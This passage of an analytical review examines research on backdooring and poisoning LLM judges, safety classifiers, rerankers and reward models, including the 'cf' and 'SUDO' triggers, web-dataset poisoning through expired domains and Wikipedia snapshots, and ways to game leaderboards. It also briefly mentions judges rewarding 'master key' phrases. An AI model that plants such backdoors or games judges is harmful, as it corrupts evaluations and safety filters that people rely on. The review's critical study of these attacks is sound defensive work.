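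Size alone is unlikely to protect a judge. The gibberish attack worked equally well on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. But GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama-3.1-8B before it complied with harmful requests. The researchers could not tell whether size was the reason, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. No one appears to have published a test of the score-raising backdoor on a judge with more than 8 billion parameters.

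### Judges that reason before scoring

Many newer models reason at length in a separate block of text before they answer. A judge of this kind might notice that an answer is poor and correct itself before scoring it. There is some evidence that models correct themselves this way on tasks other than judging.

In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions. The reasoning in the poisoned examples broke off partway with a claim that the problem was equivalent to a different one, then continued with a solution to that other problem. The researchers did not change the questions or the final answers. The trigger was the problem itself, so the attacker did not have to add a special word.

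With 280 poisoned examples, the false switch appeared in 63.75% of the model's reasoning on the targeted problems but affected only 14% of its final answers. Foerster and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the model often noticing the inconsistency and returning to a sound method. They also say the written reasoning had limited influence on the answer, because the model tended to go back to its normal logic once it reached the marker that opens the answer.

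This is less reassuring for judges than it first appears, because Foerster and colleagues corrupted only the reasoning, while the attacker in *BadJudge* corrupts only the score. If a model's written reasoning only weakly influences its answer, a judge could write an accurate critique and still give an undeserved 5.

*MirageBackdoor* (2026) poisons a model so that, when the trigger is present, it reasons correctly but then gives the attacker's chosen answer. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack generally succeeded more than 90% of the time across five models and four datasets. It relies on a specially designed training procedure, so the attacker would have to control the training, as in weight poisoning.

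Poisoned reasoning can also affect a model's answers. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), another attack on reasoning models, poisoning 2% of the data raised the success rate from 0% to over 80% and hardly changed ordinary benchmark scores.

Attackers can also target reinforcement learning, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) does so where an automatic check decides the reward. With less than 2% of the training data poisoned, the trigger reduced the models' safety performance by an average of 73%, and the attack worked on models of various sizes. A developer could train a judge similarly, by rewarding verdicts that match known ones, and an attacker who altered those known verdicts might be able to plant a trigger.

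None of these four studies attacked a judge. The closest test would be to train a reasoning judge on records with honest reasoning and false scores, then compare it with a judge that writes only short feedback. If self-correction helps, the reasoning judge should give fewer 5s to weak answers that begin with "cf".

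## Pairwise judges, safety classifiers, rerankers and reward models

Nearly all the results so far are for a judge that scores one answer from 1 to 5. Tong and colleagues also poisoned a pairwise judge, a safety classifier and a reranker (a model that sorts search results). Rando and Tramèr had earlier poisoned reward models in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). A trigger changed the verdicts in all four tasks, but success means something different in each, and clean models already meet those definitions at very different rates. In each row below, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data.

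| Task | What counts as a success | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | The judge prefers the attacker's answer to a rival's | 22.5% | 95.0% |
| Safety classification | The classifier labels an unsafe prompt safe | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| Reranking | The attacker's passage comes first | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Reward modelling | The more harmful of two replies gets the higher reward | 26.7% | 72.8% |

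### The pairwise judge

For the pairwise test, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a judge on 100,000 records from the Preference Collection. The judge then compared the attacker's answers to the 80 MT Bench questions with answers from Gemma-9b-it, an open model from Google. The attack success rate is the attacker's win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the attacker's answer. A judge choosing at random would give the attacker 50%.

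| Trigger | Access level | Attacker's wins before | Attacker's wins after | Clean agreement, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | Web poisoning | 15 of 80 (18.8%) | 25 (31.2%) | 78.75% → 65.0% |
| "cf" | Malicious annotator | 22 (27.5%) | 20 (25.0%) | 78.75% → 43.8% |
| "cf" | Weight poisoning | 18 (22.5%) | 76 (95.0%) | 78.75% → 53.8% |
| Style | Web poisoning | 21 (26.2%) | 6 (7.5%) | 76.25% → 48.8% |
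| Style | Malicious annotator | 19 (23.8%) | 6 (7.5%) | 76.25% → 42.5% |
| Style | Weight poisoning | 17 (21.2%) | 8 (10.0%) | 76.25% → 46.2% |
| Structure | Web poisoning | 17 (21.2%) | 6 (7.5%) | 77.5% → 53.75% |
| Structure | Malicious annotator | 15 (18.8%) | 5 (6.25%) | 77.5% → 46.2% |
| Structure | Weight poisoning | 17 (21.2%) | 5 (6.25%) | 77.5% → 45.0% |

Only one of the nine attacks clearly worked. It used full access and the trigger "cf", and it raised the attacker's wins from 18 to 76. On the Elo rating scale, that would move the attacker's model from about 215 points below Gemma to about 510 points above it.

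Web poisoning with "cf" gave the attacker ten more wins, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −1 to +26 percentage points. The clean judge's count ranged from 15 to 22 wins across the three "cf" rows, so much of the gain could be noise.

The malicious annotator gained nothing, which is harder to explain. In a randomly chosen pair, the answer that receives the trigger has about an even chance of having lost, so the annotator would have planted about 5,000 false verdicts. In a separate test with full access, a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 1,000 false verdicts, was enough for the attacker to win 79 of 80 comparisons (98.8%). A lack of false verdicts therefore can't explain the annotator's failure. The researchers may have put "cf" in both answers of each pair in the annotator's version. The trigger would then give the judge no information about which answer should win. This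 is a guess, but the released code should show whether it is correct.

The 98.8% at a 1% poisoning rate is also well above the point-wise judge's 76% at the same rate. A pairwise judge chooses between two verdicts instead of five, and it only has to rate a weak answer as better than another one, not as excellent. The attacker had 76 wins at a 10% rate, three fewer than at 1%, but that difference is too small to be meaningful.

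### Why the other two triggers may have failed

Style and structure worked well as triggers on the point-wise judge with full access, which gave a 5 to more than 60% of the attacker's answers. But on the pairwise judge, the attacker won fewer comparisons after the poisoning than before. Tong and colleagues do not explain this, so the explanation below is conjecture.

The final win counts for these triggers are almost the same at every access level, between 5 and 8 out of 80. If the judge had learned to penalize the triggers, the amount of false data should have made some difference. More likely, the judge learned no backdoor, and the win rate fell because the attacker's answers got worse. This fits the caption of the main results table, which implies that the "before" answers came from an unpoisoned candidate. If so, the judge first compared Gemma with a normal chatbot, and afterwards with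 one that writes like the Bible or in strings of subordinate clauses.

It is odd that the judge did not learn from the 10,000 examples it still had in which a rewritten answer won. The trigger's position may matter. "Cf" comes directly after the label "Response A", so the judge can easily associate it with the letter A. A style is spread over several sentences, and the judge has to detect which of two long answers has it before choosing a winner.

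The rewriting also badly damaged the pairwise examples. In one record, a chatbot moderates a discussion about climate change and the economy. The phrase "Praise ye the LORD" interrupts the biblical version twice, and the restructured version includes a request for a participant to address "mr. america 's taxes". A judge that learned to reward such nonsense might not recognise a candidate that writes fluent biblical English.

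Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the poisoned judge new pairs in which the same paraphrasing tools had rewritten the weaker answer. If the judge picked the rewritten answers, it had learned the trigger, but the candidate did not reproduce the trigger well enough. If the judge rejected them, it had not learned the trigger.

### Ordinary comparisons suffer too

In the successful attack, the pairwise judge's clean agreement fell from 63 matches out of 80 (79%) to 43 (54%), which Tong and colleagues describe as a "slight drop". The 95% interval after poisoning is about 43% to 64%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

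Always choosing Gemma would probably have matched the reference judge at least as often as the poisoned judge did. Before the poisoning, the judge picked Gemma 62 times and disagreed with the reference judge 17 times. If both figures come from the same answers, the reference judge picked Gemma at least 45 times, while the poisoned judge matched it 43 times.

The researchers attribute the drop to the changed labels, which alter the mix of verdicts in the training data. The effect could be large, because the triggered answer is always Response A in the published pairwise records. If this was true throughout, full access would have raised the share of "A" verdicts from about 50% to 60%, and the judge might have learned to favour whichever answer came first. But clean agreement also fell by 14 to 27 points under web poisoning, which does not change the labels, so something else must have contributed,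 perhaps a difference in how the researchers trained or tested the clean judge.

The paper again reports no results for the poisoned judge without "cf", so readers cannot tell how many of the 76 wins depend on the trigger and how many come from a general preference for the attacker's model or for the first answer. A retest would have to run the poisoned judge without the trigger and present each pair in both orders.

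### A safety classifier that already missed 45%

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a judge that labels prompts safe or unsafe so that a chatbot can refuse the unsafe ones. Any user who knows the trigger can type it into a prompt, so the attacker doesn't need a trained candidate here.

Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of a small classifier they call Llama-3.1-1B-Guard. The share of toxic prompts it labelled safe rose from 45.03% to 82.87%, while its accuracy on clean data hardly changed (92.72% to 92.74%).

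The paper reports this result as 89% in the abstract, 82.9% in the introduction, 83.9% in the case study and 83% in the conclusion. The results table gives 82.87%, as does Tong and colleagues' conference poster. The 83.9% looks like a slip for 82.9%, and nothing in the table accounts for the 89%, so 82.87% is the figure to use.

The starting rate matters more than these differences. The backdoored classifier's 83% pass rate for toxic prompts overstates the backdoor's effect if read alone, because the clean classifier already let through 45%. The backdoor added 37.84 percentage points, which cut the share of toxic prompts caught from 55% to 17%, a serious loss of about two-thirds.

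It is also unclear how a classifier could miss 45% of toxic prompts and still be 92.7% accurate. If both figures came from the same test set, the missed prompts could make up at most 7.28% of it, because that is the classifier's total error rate. Toxic prompts would then make up at most 7.28 / 45.03 ≈ 16% of the set. A classifier that labelled every prompt safe would be at least 84% accurate on such a set, so accuracy would be a poor measure of whether the classifier still worked.

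The two figures may come from different data, or the clean classifier may have missed so many prompts because the trigger was already in them. The paper doesn't name the test set or give its size, so readers can't check either explanation or calculate a confidence interval.

### The reranker

A search system often uses a fast method to collect passages that may be relevant to a query, then a slower model, the reranker, to put them in order. For example, *bge-reranker-v2-m3*, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), takes a question and a document and returns a relevance score. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot writes its answer from the top-ranked passages, so whoever controls which passage ranks first can influence the answer.

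*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that the same mechanism can judge a search system's responses or work inside the system as a reranker. An attacker who had poisoned a reranker would put the trigger in a web page and wait for the system to retrieve it.

Tong and colleagues trained a reranker on 200,000 passages from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries and passages, and put "cf" in 20,000 of them. They tested it on 6,980 queries, compared with 80 questions in their other tests. They report two kinds of measure. Hit@*k* is the share of queries for which a given passage is among the first *k* results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10) is the passage's average score over the queries, where first place scores 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on, and anything below tenth scores 0.

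| Measure | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | 0.687% | 96.9% |
| Hit@5 | 3.13% | 98.0% |
| Hit@10 | 6.81% | 98.5% |
| MRR@10 | 0.226 | 0.205 |

The triggered passage came first for about 6,760 queries, compared with about 48 in the clean column. Sampling error is negligible with so many queries.

The hit rates and the reciprocal ranks cannot refer to the same passage. If a passage is first for 96.9% of queries, those queries alone contribute 0.969 to its mean reciprocal rank, yet the table has 0.205. The clean column has the opposite problem. The highest reciprocal rank consistent with its hit rates comes from putting every passage as high as they allow:

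0.00687 × 1 + (0.0313 − 0.00687) × 1/2 + (0.0681 − 0.0313) × 1/6 ≈ 0.025

The reported 0.226 is nine times as high, probably because the hit rates track the attacker's passage while the reciprocal rank tracks the passage that answers the query.

The two measures probably also come from different lists. A triggered passage in first place would push the relevant passage down by one in nearly every list. If the poisoned reranker otherwise kept the same order, that would lower the mean reciprocal rank from 0.226 to 0.19 at best, below the reported 0.205. So the researchers probably measured the 0.205 on ordinary lists without the triggered passage, to check normal performance. If so, the backdoor lowered the reranker's mean reciprocal rank on ordinary lists by about 9%.

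The clean hit rates grow almost in proportion to *k*, as they would if the passage landed at random in a list of about 150. The paper doesn't give the length of the lists or explain how the researchers chose the passage. If they chose an arbitrary, irrelevant passage, moving it to first place is an impressive effect, but a passage that already ranked second would have needed a much smaller increase in score.

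The reranker is BERT-Base-Uncased, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters. BERT reads a text and produces numbers, from which a small added layer calculates a score. Unlike a generative judge, it writes no feedback and follows no rubric. It is therefore more like the tweet classifier than the Mistral judge, and researchers had shown years earlier that keywords can backdoor pre-trained language models of this kind. The result is good evidence that training data can compromise a reranker, but weak evidence about large language models that rank documents by reading instructions.

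### What a reward model learns

A reward model reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number, the reward. Its training data are usually pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one. The probability that reply A beats reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If reply A has a reward of 2 and reply B has a reward of 1, A has a 73% probability of winning. Training adjusts the rewards so that the replies people preferred have a high probability of winning.

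Rando and Tramèr imagined a malicious annotator who helps collect such data. The annotator writes a prompt that asks for something harmful, adds "SUDO" at the end and marks the more harmful reply as better. To simulate this, they added "SUDO" to randomly chosen prompts in Anthropic's public dataset of harmlessness comparisons and swapped the labels for those prompts. They trained reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and tested each on about 2,200 pairs.

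The trigger is in the prompt, so both replies follow it. In *BadJudge*, "cf" is in one answer, and a judge can simply learn that it is worth extra points. That wouldn't work here. If "SUDO" added *c* points to both rewards, the difference would stay the same:

(*r*_A + *c*) − (*r*_B + *c*) = *r*_A − *r*_B

The reward model has to learn that "SUDO" reverses the value of a harmful reply, which is more complicated. The table shows the models' accuracy, which is how often they gave the harmless reply the higher reward. Lower accuracy with the trigger means a more successful attack.

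| Poisoning rate | 7B, without trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, without trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

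With 212 poisoned pairs, 0.5% of the data, the trigger pushed accuracy below the 50% expected by chance, so the models scored the harmful reply higher more often than not. Poisoning 5% of the data made the attack nearly as strong as it could be. At full strength, the trigger would reverse every verdict a model gives without it. A 7B model is right about 74% of the time without the trigger, so a full reversal would lower its accuracy to about 26%.

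The larger model was no safer. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed at any poisoning rate. This is much stronger evidence of stealth than the clean agreement figures in *BadJudge*, because the test set is more than 25 times as large. Other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign, worked similarly.

Choosing which records to poison had mixed effects. Rando and Tramèr tested an attacker who picks the pairs that a clean reward model rates as differing most in harm. At a 3% poisoning rate, this lowered the 7B model's accuracy with the trigger to 29.0%, compared with 38.2% for random choice. At 0.5%, random choice lowered accuracy more, to 42.5% compared with 49.1% for the chosen pairs.

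### How the trigger reaches the trained model

A chatbot developer uses the reward model in the next stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. Rando and Tramèr used a common method called PPO. In outline, it looks for weights that make this quantity as large as possible on average:

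reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the chatbot's replies have moved from those of the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly training penalizes it. The penalty keeps the replies in normal language while training raises their reward.

The developer reuses the annotator's prompts, so some of the training prompts still end in "SUDO". When the chatbot writes a harmful reply to one of these, the poisoned reward model tends to give the reply a high reward. If this happens often enough, the chatbot learns to give harmful replies after "SUDO". Users of the finished chatbot don't interact with the reward model, but the backdoor is now in the chatbot's weights.

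The researchers tested the chatbots on 224 new prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model rate the replies. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared once 5% of the data was poisoned and was stronger at 10%. In one example, a user asks whether to run over a person who is blocking their car. When the prompt included the trigger "SUDO", the 7B chatbot trained with 4% poisoning asked the user not to do it, while the one trained with 10% told them to go ahead. Without the trigger, the chatbots' replies stayed about as harmless as before.

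So backdooring the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data as pushing the reward model's accuracy below 50%. One reason is that in RLHF, the chatbot has to produce a harmful reply itself before the reward model can reward it, and its earlier training has made such replies rare. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, a poisoned record contains the exact text that the attacker wants the model to learn.

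Suppose the chatbot writes a harmful reply to one in 50 prompts with the trigger. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, one pass through the data includes 212 triggered prompts and produces about four harmful replies to reward. At 5%, it includes about 2,130 triggered prompts and produces about 43 harmful replies. The rewards are also less reliable at the lower rate. The 7B reward model preferred the harmful reply in 57.5% of triggered pairs at 0.5%, and in 71.8% at 5%. The drift penalty probably makes it even harder for a few weak rewards to change the chatbot.

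Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason. Human annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to tolerate much label noise, and that tolerance may also protect it against an attacker's false labels.

The 5% threshold depends on the set-up. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough when the chatbot trained on it twice, although the backdoor was weaker than with 5% and one pass. Two passes at 3% contain more triggered prompts than one pass at 5%, so the backdoor's strength doesn't depend only on how many of them the chatbot sees. A 3% rate also worked when the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, but the backdoor did not extend far beyond that topic.

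Where the attack did work, the backdoor was unusually broad, applying even to prompts and topics that were not in the poisoned data. It did not generalise this way when the researchers used the same data for supervised fine-tuning alone.

The experiment assumes that nobody checks the labels and that the same prompts appear in both training stages. If a developer used fresh prompts for reinforcement learning, the chatbot might never see "SUDO" and so never learn the behaviour. The replies in the dataset also came from other models, so the attack might work differently if annotators rated replies from the developer's own model. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that a 5% poisoning rate may be impractical.

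### Later work on preference data

Backdoors can also have targets other than harmful replies. *Backdoors in RLVR* describes an earlier attack, RankPoison, that used a trigger to make the trained model's replies much longer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes factual questions, such as which US state grows the most peaches. A clean reward model prefers the correct answer, California, but a backdoored one prefers Georgia when "SUDO" follows the question. The paper treats such backdoors as an extreme form of a wider weakness, in which small changes that preserve meaning reverse a reward model's preference.

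Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot itself on the pairs, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. This removes a step between the poisoned data and the chatbot, which might make the attack easier.

A result from October 2026 is evidence that a model can learn to favor an attacker's replies in training without reliably showing the intended behavior. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make two models express a negative view of AI whenever a question was about it. The attack succeeded in 30% of cases for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model, even though both models gave the attacker's reply a higher probability than the rejected one on nearly all the poisoned training pairs.

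These findings are compatible because DPO compares only two replies, while a chatbot chooses among countless possible ones. Suppose a model gives the attacker's reply a probability of one in a million and the rejected reply one in a billion. It prefers the attacker's reply by a factor of 1,000, but will almost never write it. A success rate measured by comparing two given replies can therefore greatly overstate how often a chatbot will do what the attacker wants.

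The poisoned models in *GREAT* responded to their trigger, angry messages, much more reliably at the same 10% rate. *GREAT* used the poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning as well as for DPO. The supervised stage trains the model directly to write the harmful replies, which may explain much of the difference, although the models and target behaviours also differed.

None of these experiments trained a chatbot with a judge like the one in *BadJudge*, which rewards a trigger in the answer. With such a judge, the chatbot would have to write "cf" by chance before training could reinforce it, and an ordinary chatbot hardly ever does. Common openings such as "Thought process:" are much more likely to appear by chance, which may be why models have learned to use master keys through reinforcement learning without an attacker's help. An attacker who wanted a chatbot to learn a planted trigger this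 way would do better to choose a phrase it already writes occasionally.

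## Whether judges in use could be poisoned this way

Tong and colleagues trained all of their poisoned judges themselves. For the attack to work on a judge that somebody else relies on, five things have to be true:

1. Records altered by the attacker get into the judge's training data.
2. Those records give high scores to answers that contain the trigger.
3. Any later training leaves the backdoor in place.
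4. The attacker's candidate emits the trigger and nobody objects.
5. The judge's verdict decides something worth cheating for.

### Getting text into web-scale datasets

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found cheap ways to slip altered content into datasets that developers collect from the internet. Tong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that poisoning web data is realistic.

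One method exploits image datasets that contain only captions and links. Each developer has to download the images, often years after someone compiled the list. By then, some of the domain names in the links have expired, and whoever buys one controls what its links return. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. Researchers bought a few expired names from each of ten datasets and counted the requests. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

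The buyer of a domain can put a mismatched image under an old caption, but cannot change the caption itself. In a private simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model then misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

Their other method targets Wikipedia, which is closer to the text used to train language models. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and an attacker can predict when each article will be captured. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live site. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, although bans and limits on editing would lower the figure in practice.

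Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. The $60 purchase would fail against a developer who checks the hashes. But checking also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website resizes them. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. General web crawls are harder to protect because there is no trusted original to compare them with.

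### Why a web page is not a scored record

An attacker can therefore plausibly get text into the data used for pretraining. Judges, however, are fine-tuned on scored records. The web-poisoning test in *BadJudge* put "cf" directly into such records, so it did not test whether an attacker could get it there from a web page.

A web page could become a scored record only if a developer collected its text as an answer and someone scored it. This could not have happened in the Feedback Collection, because GPT-4 wrote the answers. The collection also stores the answers themselves instead of links, so an attacker cannot replace an answer with a worse one after it gets a high score. In an image dataset that stores links, someone who buys a lapsed domain can replace the images this way.

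A rare-word trigger might also be removed before training if the developer has a language model rewrite the training examples. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested this with three commercial models, and all three removed the rare-token trigger every time. A trigger based on subject matter, text about AI, remained in more than 99% of examples because it was part of the meaning. An attacker who expected rewriting would need a trigger of that kind, but neither of the less literal triggers in *BadJudge* worked under web poisoning.

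The attacker could instead poison the general model that the judge is built on. Tong and colleagues argue that GPT-4 could be attacked this way, but they did not poison any model's pretraining. Souly and colleagues did, but their goal was to make the model produce gibberish, which is a simpler target. The web-poisoning result in *BadJudge* is weak evidence for a danger from the open web. The attack produced almost no top scores, even though the test placed the attacker's text in the scored data, where a web page would not normally appear.

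### Annotators and open preference data

Annotators are better placed to poison a judge because they supply the scores. Tong and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's public preference data, for which an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two models and rated them. The annotator controlled the prompt and the rating but did not write the answers, where the experiment put the trigger "cf". The example better fits Rando and Tramèr's attack on reward models, which put the trigger in the prompt.

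How much one person can contribute varies greatly between datasets. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors compare chatbots, and lists the number of contributors to three collections of human preferences. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Dataset | Conversations | Contributors | Average per contributor | Average contributors needed for 1% |
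|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | 338,704 | 143 | 2,369 | 1.4 |
| OpenAssistant | 66,497 | 13,500 | 4.9 | 135 |
| Chatbot Arena | 243,329 | 90,051 | 2.7 | 901 |

One busy annotator could have supplied 1% of Anthropic's data. Supplying the same share on an open website would take hundreds of accounts, or one account with a conspicuous number of votes. Small paid teams are easier to vet, but each member supplies a larger share of the data.

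A 1% share may not be enough, though. Tong and colleagues tested the malicious annotator only at a poisoning rate of 10%, which would take about 14 of Anthropic's 143 contributors working together. Even at that rate, the annotator's attack gained nothing on the pairwise judge, the type normally trained on preference data.

### Published datasets and downloaded judges

Someone who publishes a whole dataset of judging examples chooses the inputs, the scores and which records to alter. This gives them full access, so the strongest results in *BadJudge* apply to anyone who can persuade a developer to train a judge on their dataset.

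BenchDoor, the attack in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, gives the developer a reason to accept poisoned data, because the data raises the model's score on a known benchmark as well as planting a backdoor. The researchers tested five versions of the attack on three tasks with two small open models. They poisoned between 2% and 10% of the source data. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs with the trigger. In the version where the attacker altered only the training data, the score on a clean benchmark rose by 2 to 37 percentage points.

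On two of the three tasks, the researchers compared the results with a model that had received no extra training, so the clean examples in the dataset could account for most of the improvement. A clean dataset of the same kind might help a developer just as much. The researchers ran each combination once, and they acknowledge that they did not measure whether developers would adopt the data. None of the tasks was judging, but developers would have a similar incentive to adopt a dataset that made a judge agree more often with people, and few of them would read all of it.

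An attacker can also publish a judge that already contains the backdoor. Tong and colleagues call most full-access settings impractical, but this one may be the most practical of all, because the attacker only has to attract users and does not have to get past anyone's data checks.

*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) measures how often people download altered models, using a month of downloads in spring 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Fine-tuned versions of existing models made up 22% of downloads for text generation, and quantized versions, which are compressed to save memory, made up 15%. One individual's quantized copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads in May 2025, nearly as many as Microsoft's own version.

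These figures cover text-generation models in general, so they do not show how many people download judges, but they do show that many users accept weights from someone other than the original developer. The attack on a competitor seems less practical because it relies on a poisoned adapter, and adapters accounted for only 0.01% of the text-generation downloads, or roughly 20,000 out of 220 million.

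Suri and colleagues also argue that leaderboards can spread malicious models, because users trust a high rank. They built a general method for hiding harmful behaviour in a model while keeping its ranking high, and applied it to four kinds of model, including text generators. People could adopt a poisoned judge in the same way if it did well in a public ranking of judges, since the ranking's tests would not include the trigger.

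### Whether later training removes the backdoor

The backdoor is most likely to keep working if the victim uses a downloaded judge unchanged, because further fine-tuning may remove much of its effect. Tong and colleagues continued training their weight-poisoned judge on clean data, and the number of attacker's answers scoring 5 fell from 75 out of 80 to 5. The mean score fell from 4.90 to 2.79, still well above the clean judge's 1.51. Some of the backdoor may have survived, or the extra training may have raised the judge's scores in general.

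Kurita and colleagues, by contrast, found that a backdoor in a pre-trained model could survive fine-tuning for a new task. The two results are compatible, because clean judging data pairs weak answers with their correct scores and so directly opposes the attacker's training, while training for another purpose may not change the trigger's effect.

The order of training therefore favours attackers who act later. A poisoned web page enters at the start, before the developer's instruction tuning and judge training. Poisoned judging records enter near the end. An attacker who publishes a finished judge acts last, unless the user customises it.

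### Whether anyone notices the trigger

The attacker owns the candidate model, so they can easily make it start every answer with "cf", but it is harder to keep people from asking why. Automated testing helps the attacker because a program can pass hundreds of answers to the judge without anyone reading them. The attacker could also enter a version that emits "cf" and release a normal one to the public, although anyone who reran the test on the public version would get a lower score.

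Safety classifiers and rerankers are more exposed than a judge that ranks chatbots, since the attacker has no candidate to train and hide.

### AlpacaEval

Tong and colleagues write that their main results show that judges such as those behind the AlpacaEval leaderboard are at risk. AlpacaEval is an automated test that prompts a commercial OpenAI model to compare a candidate's answers with a baseline model's. The study did not poison that judge, and an outsider could not fine-tune OpenAI's copy of it.

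A November 2024 version of AlpacaEval's *alpaca eval* page recommends a GPT-4 Turbo setting as the judge. The choice seems to have changed little since. In July 2026, the *alpaca eval* page for EvalScope, a separate testing toolkit, still listed a November 2023 preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge for the test's 805 questions.

An attacker can't poison AlpacaEval's current judge by publishing text today, because the model has already been trained. The poisoned text would have had to reach OpenAI before the model's release. The risk would return if AlpacaEval moved to a newer judge, but the attacker would still have to plant a backdoor through pretraining or through OpenAI's private data.

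Two easier ways to cheat don't require access to anyone's training data. In May 2024, AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard* page asked contributors to run their own model on the questions, have the judge score the answers and submit the results. A dishonest contributor could alter the results before submitting them, and would succeed if nobody repeated the test. They could also look for strings that raise scores from a clean judge, as Zhao and colleagues did.

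### Chatbot Arena

The other leaderboard in *BadJudge* is Chatbot Arena, where the judges are people. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the process: a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad", and the site reveals the names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use. The site had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which still describes its ratings as based on human preferences.

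Human voters have no training data for an attacker to poison. Tong and colleagues nevertheless state that an attacker "need only poison 2400 questions and 900 votes" to make the judge prefer the attacker's model 98.75% of the time. This can only apply to a separate judge that someone trains on Arena's data. Such a judge is possible, because Chiang and colleagues planned to release more than 100,000 of the votes, but poisoning it would not change Arena's own ranking.

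Tong and colleagues also misstate the size of the data. They describe it as 240,000 questions and 90,000 votes, and take 1% of each, but Chiang and colleagues report about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. The attacker would therefore need about 2,400 votes, which about 900 users would supply if each cast the average number.

The 98.75% comes from the test in which the attacker had full access and chose which records to alter. A visitor to Arena is more like the malicious annotator, whose attack on the pairwise judge failed. The visitor has less power than that annotator in one respect, because they write the prompt and cannot insert "cf" into just one of the two answers. The attacker would also need a model on the site that puts "cf" in its answers.

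An attacker with 900 cooperative voters could have them vote for the attacker's model instead of using them to poison a judge. The voters would first have to recognise the model among the unnamed ones. Suri and colleagues point out that an attacker can give a model a distinctive style so that voters recognise it, so a trigger could be more useful on Arena as a signal to people than to a poisoned judge. Arena has some protection against organised voting. Chiang and colleagues describe a statistical test that looks for unusual patterns in a user's votes by comparing them with earlier votes on the same pairs of models.

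### Where a poisoned judge could do damage

Automated verdicts affect decisions that matter, although the two leaderboards are poor examples. LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, compared Arena with three cheaper tests. The last column shows how closely each test's ranking of 20 leading models matched Arena's, with 100% meaning the same order.

| Test | Judge | Cost per model | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
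|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | Very high | – |
| MT Bench | Language model | $10 | 91.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Language model | $10 | 90.8% |
| Arena-Hard | Language model | $25 | 94.1% |

A developer comparing dozens of versions of a model has good reason to pay $10 or $25 per evaluation for a language-model judge instead of recruiting people. Once others trust these scores, a model's owner has a reason to raise them dishonestly. Many public rankings are also open to outsiders. Of the 24 leaderboards that Suri and colleagues examined, 13 accepted models from outside contributors.

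A high rank can be valuable, but its effect on downloads is hard to measure. Suri and colleagues mention Dolphin, a model without institutional backing that had nearly 1.5 million downloads in May 2025. A little-known developer can therefore reach many users, but those users may not have come from a leaderboard, since a useful model can spread by other means.

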